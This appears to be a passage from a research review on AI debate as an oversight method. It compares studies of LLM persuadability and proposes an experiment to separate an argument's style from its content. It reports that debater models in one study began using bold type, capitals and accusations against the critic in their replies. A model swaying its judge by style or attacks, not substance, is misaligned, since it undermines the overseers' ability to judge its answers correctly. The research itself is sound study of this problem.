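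*Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models as Legal Decision Tools* (2026) varied the content of the arguments rather than their style. It gave one model advocate a summary of the arguments from the original court case and left the opposing advocate to invent its own. The advocate with the summary won more often in all eight combinations of advocate and judge, though the difference was statistically significant in only one. The legal content seems to have mattered a little, but the comparison doesn't show how much of the remaining persuasion came from style.

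Liu and colleagues told their debaters which methods to use, so they could not test whether debaters learn such methods in training. Kenton and colleagues saw similar methods emerge in their mathematics debates when they weakened the judge and let the solver reply to the critic. The solver began to use bold type, capital letters and accusations against the critic in its replies. But allowing a reply also made the judge more accurate, almost matching a stronger judge who saw no reply. The replies may have helped because of their mathematics, their emphatic style, or both. Rewriting them calmly, with the same mathematics, and showing them to the same judge would separate these explanations.

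### A design that would isolate style

A better experiment would use dozens of questions with known answers instead of four. For each debate, the experimenter would list the claims, reasons, links and stated certainty in one side's speeches, then regenerate the speeches from that list, once in the original style and once in the new one. People who don't know the verdicts would compare the two versions claim by claim and reject pairs whose content differs. The experimenter would show judges every remaining pair, whether or not it had influenced a model.

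The opponent's rebuttal would also come in two forms.

| Regenerated speeches | Rebuttal kept as it was | Rebuttal written in reply |
|---|---|---|
| Original style | Effect of a new draft | Effect of a new draft and a reply |
| New style | Adds the effect of style | Shows how much of that effect survives a reply |

Comparing the rows in the first column shows the effect of style when the debate is fixed, and comparing them in the second shows its effect when the opponent can answer. The correct and incorrect sides would receive each version equally often, and the analysis would allow the effect of style to vary between questions.

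This would need many more people. An experimenter needs about 380 verdicts in evenly matched debates to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 7.2 points, the estimated shift for jargon. Subtracting the shift produced by neutral drafts raises that number to about 1,500, because both shifts are uncertain and each needs its own participants. Testing the second form of rebuttal would double the number, and variation between questions would raise it further.
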